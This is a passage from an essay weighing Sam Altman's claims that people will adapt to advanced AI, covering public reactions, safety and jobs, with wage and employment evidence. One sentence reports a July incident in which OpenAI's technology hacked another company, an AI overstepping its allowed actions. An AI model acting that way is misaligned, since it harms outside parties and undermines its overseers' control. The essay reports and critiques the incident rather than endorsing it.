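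Williams notes that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. It would have been huge news on any other day. The commentator Alberto Romero insisted that the Riemann proof changes everything, but anticipated the reply that "if every event changes everything, then nothing changes at all" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Altman remarked in his December podcast interview with Andreessen Horowitz, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation, that people were already saying that of course the models could do such mathematics, although hardly any expert had predicted it at the start of the year.

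If people simply get used to new AI abilities, mathematicians should have been among the calmest, because they had watched AI produce one result after another for months. The slow-adoption view explains their distress better, because a computer can check a proof within a day and no organisation has to change before the result can be used. But mathematicians also care more than other people about the Riemann hypothesis, which would make them react strongly under any explanation.

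For the same reason, everyone else's calm is weak evidence that people get used to new AI abilities. Yates concedes that the proof will probably not change many people's lives, and people do not need to get used to something that never affected them.

The public did react to the dangers of AI. Attention to the risk of human extinction surged in September, and Altman told Fortune that week that he was mostly grateful that many more people were grappling with the issues. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. Neither event shows whether public concern will last, because attention can fade. The Pew survey that found 17% of Americans positive about AI predates these events, and measuring a trend would require asking the same question repeatedly.

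People can also be alarmed without changing how they live. Aaronson recounts a conversation with his wife about a water leak, in which he told her that many of the smartest people he knows expect the world as we know it to end within 12 to 18 months. She replied, "We should still fix the leak." The repair alone would not reveal what either of them expected from AI.

### Altman's sense of time

In 2025 Altman predicted that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". Stanciuc reports that on the December podcast he asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In the Chinese translation, he adds that his altered sense of time is the strangest part of the experience so far and affects him more than any other change in his life. Days earlier he had called the rate of change "astonishing" (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*).

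Few people have seen more of advanced AI than Altman, so he should be among the first to find it routine. He does seem used to individual surprises. When Fortune's interviewer mentioned "a wild week of news" in September, he answered, "They're all wild now." But he has not got used to how quickly the surprises come. This fits the idea that people can adjust to each new ability without adjusting to the pace.

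The interviewer replied that history is no longer a guide, because events now move at such a different speed. (The introduction to the translation attributes this thought to Altman, but in the transcript the interviewer says it.) If the interviewer is right, the essay loses much of its support. Altman wrote that "if history is any guide" people would find new things to do and want, but their earlier adjustments took decades.

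### Calm, coping and safety

Altman moves from "pretty used to it" to "manageable", treating a lack of amazement as a sign that people can cope. Coping also requires the time and means to respond, and people can have both and still be in danger. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Newsweek's Tom Sanders reports that these weaknesses had always existed, so years of calm were not evidence that people's data was safe.

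US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But however impressed people are by AI, companies need to replace the vulnerable encryption before attackers find the same flaws. 凤凰网 reports that eight large technology companies have moved their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027. Altman advised against panic but called the change difficult and urged people to start now.

The essay goes further and claims that people "are capable of adapting to almost anything". Mowshowitz objects that nobody can adapt to a change that kills them, and that people cannot adapt their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. In chess, humans first beat computers and then lost to them. People adapted by playing alongside computers, and for a while a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. As the machines improved further, the human eventually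 added nothing.

Altman answers in the essay that "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He expects many mistakes, and some things to go "really wrong", but thinks people will learn from them. In August he defended the same approach to safety, arguing that developers learn more from real use and accident reports than from closed laboratory exercises, and citing ChatGPT's billion users as evidence that it works. The July accident in which OpenAI's technology hacked another company gives his argument some support, since he called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and the company paused training to strengthen its safeguards.

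People were still able to learn from that accident, but Mowshowitz's objection concerns accidents after which they could not. He also asks what "society" means once AI systems are the most capable agents in it. Resilience is a good answer to damage that people have time to repair before the next failure. The podcast interviewer, who also calls himself a natural accelerationist, doubted that people would have that time. He told Altman that every technology since fire has had good and bad effects, but that people used to have time to limit the bad ones.

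## The farmer who would call today's jobs fake

Altman's third comparison is about work. Adjusting to AI here means finding another way to earn a living, which is harder than getting used to a chatbot.

### From the lamplighter to the farmer

Altman first made a similar comparison in *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that many of today's jobs "would have looked like trifling wastes of time" a few hundred years ago, but nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter, someone who lit street lamps by hand. Allan, who quotes the passage on a personal website, found the essay compelling until that paragraph. Altman added that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* objects that the lamplighter was already surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day but had no access to it.

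In the 2025 essay, the observer is a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago. Seeing our plentiful food and luxuries, he would think many of us have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain ourselves. Altman hopes we would find jobs a thousand years from now "very fake" too, and has no doubt they will feel important to the people doing them. This newer version no longer includes anyone who, like the lamplighter, lost a job to technology.

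The best-known version comes from an interview at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, in October 2025. In *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more*, the interviewer, Cheung (2025), brought up the farmer. He said that a farmer fifty years ago would not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs. But he added that those jobs came "out of kind of nothing", whereas AI may hit a billion knowledge workers before any new jobs exist. He asked Altman whether that worried him.

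"Totally," Altman answered. He said the farmer would look at his job and Cheung's and say "that's not real work", because farming keeps people alive. Altman's own job felt real to him, but he said that if we could see future jobs, we might think ours were less real than the farmer's and much more real than the future ones. He had "some short-term worries" about a fast transition, but was willing to bet that human drives would give people plenty to do.

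Altman was describing the farmer's opinion, which applied to Altman's own job as much as to the jobs that AI threatens. Several outlets instead reported it as a claim that the jobs AI destroys were never real. Landymore's headline in Futurism suggested that such jobs perhaps "weren't even 'real work' to start with", and TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?* had a similar headline. Shein (2025), writing for eWeek, also misattributed Cheung's phrase about jobs coming out of nothing to Altman.

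TechRadar links the remark to what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which the people doing them secretly think are pointless. Altman claims nearly the opposite, that people find their jobs meaningful even when an outsider would not. Landymore objects, more convincingly than in his headline, that Cheung had asked about people who lose their jobs before new ones appear, but Altman talked mostly about how the new jobs would look.

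### What the argument leaves out

The comparison amounts to this argument:

1. A farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake.
2. Those jobs still matter to the people who do them.
3. So a job can look frivolous to an outsider and be worth doing.
4. The jobs of the far future will look frivolous to us.
5. So they may still be worth doing.

Mowshowitz doubts that the farmer would call today's jobs fake. He thinks that the farmer, once over the shock, would sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer does today, and would see the fake ones as he saw jobs at his king's court. This objection barely weakens Altman's argument, which requires only that some jobs look frivolous.

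A bigger problem is that Altman assumes people will have these jobs. Every step of his argument would still hold if AI did all the paid work and people filled their days with unpaid hobbies. To reassure a worker, he also needs to show that people will do the new work and be paid for it. A subsistence farmer is a poor guide to pay because he ate most of what he grew and did not depend on anyone hiring him.

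Altman has suggested two ways to fill this gap. The first is that people "seem to want unlimited stuff", as he said in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But unlimited wants only guarantee demand for goods and services, which AI might supply. The second, more promising idea is the essay's premise that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. He applied this to jobs in a February 2026 speech in Delhi, saying it will be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways" (GPUs are the chips that run AI) but easy in others, because people care more about each other than about machines (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026).

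Mowshowitz accepts the premise only in exceptional cases. He writes that AI will be better at anything people can do, "except insofar as the thing doesn't count unless a human does it". Chess is one such exception. People still want to watch two humans play, and the contest loses its meaning if a computer helps them. So Altman is right about chess, but only a small number of players can make a living from it because most of the audience wants to watch the best.

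The same may hold for nursing, live music or teaching small children. It is less likely to hold for work in which the customer never meets the worker. Nineteenth-century buyers presumably cared about other people too, but they still bought factory cloth instead of cloth from hand weavers. People can also care about machines. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Altman's premise is therefore a reason to expect some jobs to survive, but nobody knows how many.

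### What cheap AI does to pay

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and AI can do an hour of her work equally well for $2. A client who doesn't care whether a person or an AI does the translation will not pay her much more than $2. She might keep her job at that rate, and employment figures would look healthy even though her income had collapsed. But if a minimum-wage law forbade the rate, she would lose the job.

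The result is different if AI can do only part of the work. Suppose a job takes ten hours and the client will pay up to $300. If AI does nine hours for $18 and only a person can do the tenth, up to $282 remains for that hour. How much of it the translator gets depends on how many other people could do the same work. But once AI can do the tenth hour too, the price of that hour falls to $2. A steady improvement in AI could therefore raise her pay for years and then suddenly cut it to almost nothing.

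Pay would fall less if AI stayed scarce, because companies would use their limited chips on the work that earned the most and leave the rest to people. But Altman forecasts that AI will become abundant and that the cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of electricity. He puts the electricity used per query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about 0.005 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an hour of the translator's work took a thousand such queries, the electricity would cost about five cents, so by his own forecast $2 is too high.

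He also expects prices to fall. He said on the December podcast that AI is "massively deflationary", and Sanders reports his view that GDP may go down while quality of life goes up a lot. Lower prices make up for lower pay only if the things people have to buy get cheaper. If the translator used to spend $10 of every $30 she earned on rent, and her rent stays the same, she cannot afford it on $2 an hour even if everything else is free.

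Altman gives an example of new work that pays. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), he describes a man who used GPT-5.6 to write software for a small niche in an industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month each, or $25,000 a month in total. Altman said that hiring engineers to write it would have cost millions. The man was paid for knowing what his customers needed. But if AI becomes as cheap as Altman expects, the customers could ask it for the same program themselves, and he would struggle to keep charging them $500 a month.

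When Mowshowitz put Robin Hanson's question about scientists' wages to an OpenAI model, its guess was a raise of perhaps 10%. Competition matters here too, because if every scientist has the same AI tools, none can use them to bargain for higher pay than the others.

People who cannot live on their wages would need some other income. Altman writes that a richer world could consider new policies, and the policy writer Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would say which ones. Mowshowitz defends Altman's silence on the grounds that the world is not rich enough yet and that anyone who names a policy now will be attacked for its painful trade-offs. But he doubts that people could enforce a social contract on whoever controls superintelligence. He expects a very rich world to treat its poorer members well, even though nothing would force it to.

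OpenAI has since called for rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, in a 13-page paper from April 2026, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (Goldman, 2026). Critics described the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

### The precedent of the industrial revolution

Altman cites job change after the industrial revolution as "a good recent example" of people finding new work, and the long-run record supports him. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, yet the rest did not end up permanently unemployed. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, compared job titles across US censuses and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have named those jobs, so our failure to imagine the jobs of 2100 is weak evidence that there won't be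 any.

Autor and colleagues also found that new work grew where technology complemented workers, and that automation eroded demand for labour, more strongly after 1980. Since then, new jobs have mostly been well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid service jobs. People did all this new work because no machine could. Mowshowitz expects that to change, since a sufficiently capable AI could learn a new job as soon as it appeared.

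The early decades of industrialisation are also less comforting than the long run. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and wages 123%. Someone who started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old by the time wages caught up. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Frey describes skilled craftsmen who lost their livelihoods to machines simple enough for children to run. Many never recovered, though their grandchildren were better off.

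Writers on labour's side add that the catching up was not automatic. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), Brian Merchant defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He argues that they objected to owners using machines to cut pay and replace skilled workers, not to technology itself. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson credit the later gains partly to unions and political reform, which gave workers the power to demand a share.

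This is a serious problem for Altman's precedent. Workers could bargain because their strikes stopped the factories. If AI can do workers' jobs, a strike costs the employer little. An abrupt takeoff would also leave much less time for retraining than the sixty years Allen describes.

### The evidence so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the clearest sign of an effect on jobs. It uses ADP payroll records from firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about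 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than more of them leaving. It occurs mostly where AI does tasks in a worker's place. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to explain all of it.

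*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites broader, national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also cites research on freelancers, who lack the protection of long-term contracts. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Similarly, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaced workers more directly.

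So far there is no clear sign that AI is pushing wages towards its own cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted how many people they employ rather than base pay. By contrast, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares whole occupations and reports slower wage growth in exposed ones but no significant difference in employment. A smaller gap in wage growth already existed between 2015 and 2019, however, so AI cannot explain all of it.

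Past employment data may also be a poor guide to the effects of more capable systems. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Professionals had completed the projects for an average of just over $20 an hour, and the agents received the same briefs. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so this figure is only a baseline.

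The index leaves out work that requires a team or continual contact with the client, where Altman's premise about caring for people would matter most. ADP's data end in June 2026, so they cannot show the effect of any model released after that.

### Altman's change of precedent

On 11 March 2026, Altman told an infrastructure summit that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if it becomes hard to "outwork a GPU" in many current jobs. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as concluding, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." Altman also said that almost every company making layoffs now blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason. He still expected people to invent new roles eventually, but predicted a painful few years first. Three weeks earlier, in Delhi, he had followed the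 same remark about GPUs with the reassurance that people care about people, but in March he conceded that this does not settle how workers keep their bargaining power.

He then began to present the outcome as a choice. AI could bring "a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery", he told the UN Security Council on 23 September, or an industrial revolution "of upheaval and disarray". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he said there are many things AI cannot and should not automate. He and Pachocki had made a similar point in a note quoted in TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. In the 2025 essay, he had claimed that human nature would keep people in work. On his newer view, companies and governments would have to hold back from automating some jobs, and a company that held back alone would risk losing business to one that did not.

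On the December podcast, the interviewer called the industrial revolution the best analogy for what is coming, and Altman recommended reading about the Renaissance as well. In 凤凰网's translation, he says that industrialisation brought material abundance but that factory shifts and mindless work made people feel less human, while the Renaissance changed people's sense of what they could do. Another translation on 凤凰网 adds "if all goes well", which makes the comparison more of a hope than a forecast. Eighteen months earlier, he had used the industrial revolution as his example of successful adjustment.

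The interviewer worried that for people of his age, retraining would feel like leaving a farm to work in a Ford factory. Altman replied that AI is unusually easy to learn, since a child or an 85-year-old can quickly learn to do impressive things with ChatGPT's voice mode. But this ease does not help people earn money from AI, because employers pay little for a skill that anyone can learn in an afternoon.

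In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026), who heads the Abundance Institute, thinks Altman has chosen the wrong model. He argues that Renaissance patrons spent their wealth on their own palaces and churches, while industrialisation eventually raised living standards for everyone. Around 1800, one English child in three died before age five, compared with about one in 200 today. He fears that the regulation Altman wants would turn AI companies into the new patrons.

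His comparison of child deaths spans two centuries, so it skips the decades when wages lagged. But he notes that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. If Altman wants to use the Renaissance as his model, he needs to explain why ordinary workers would do better this time.
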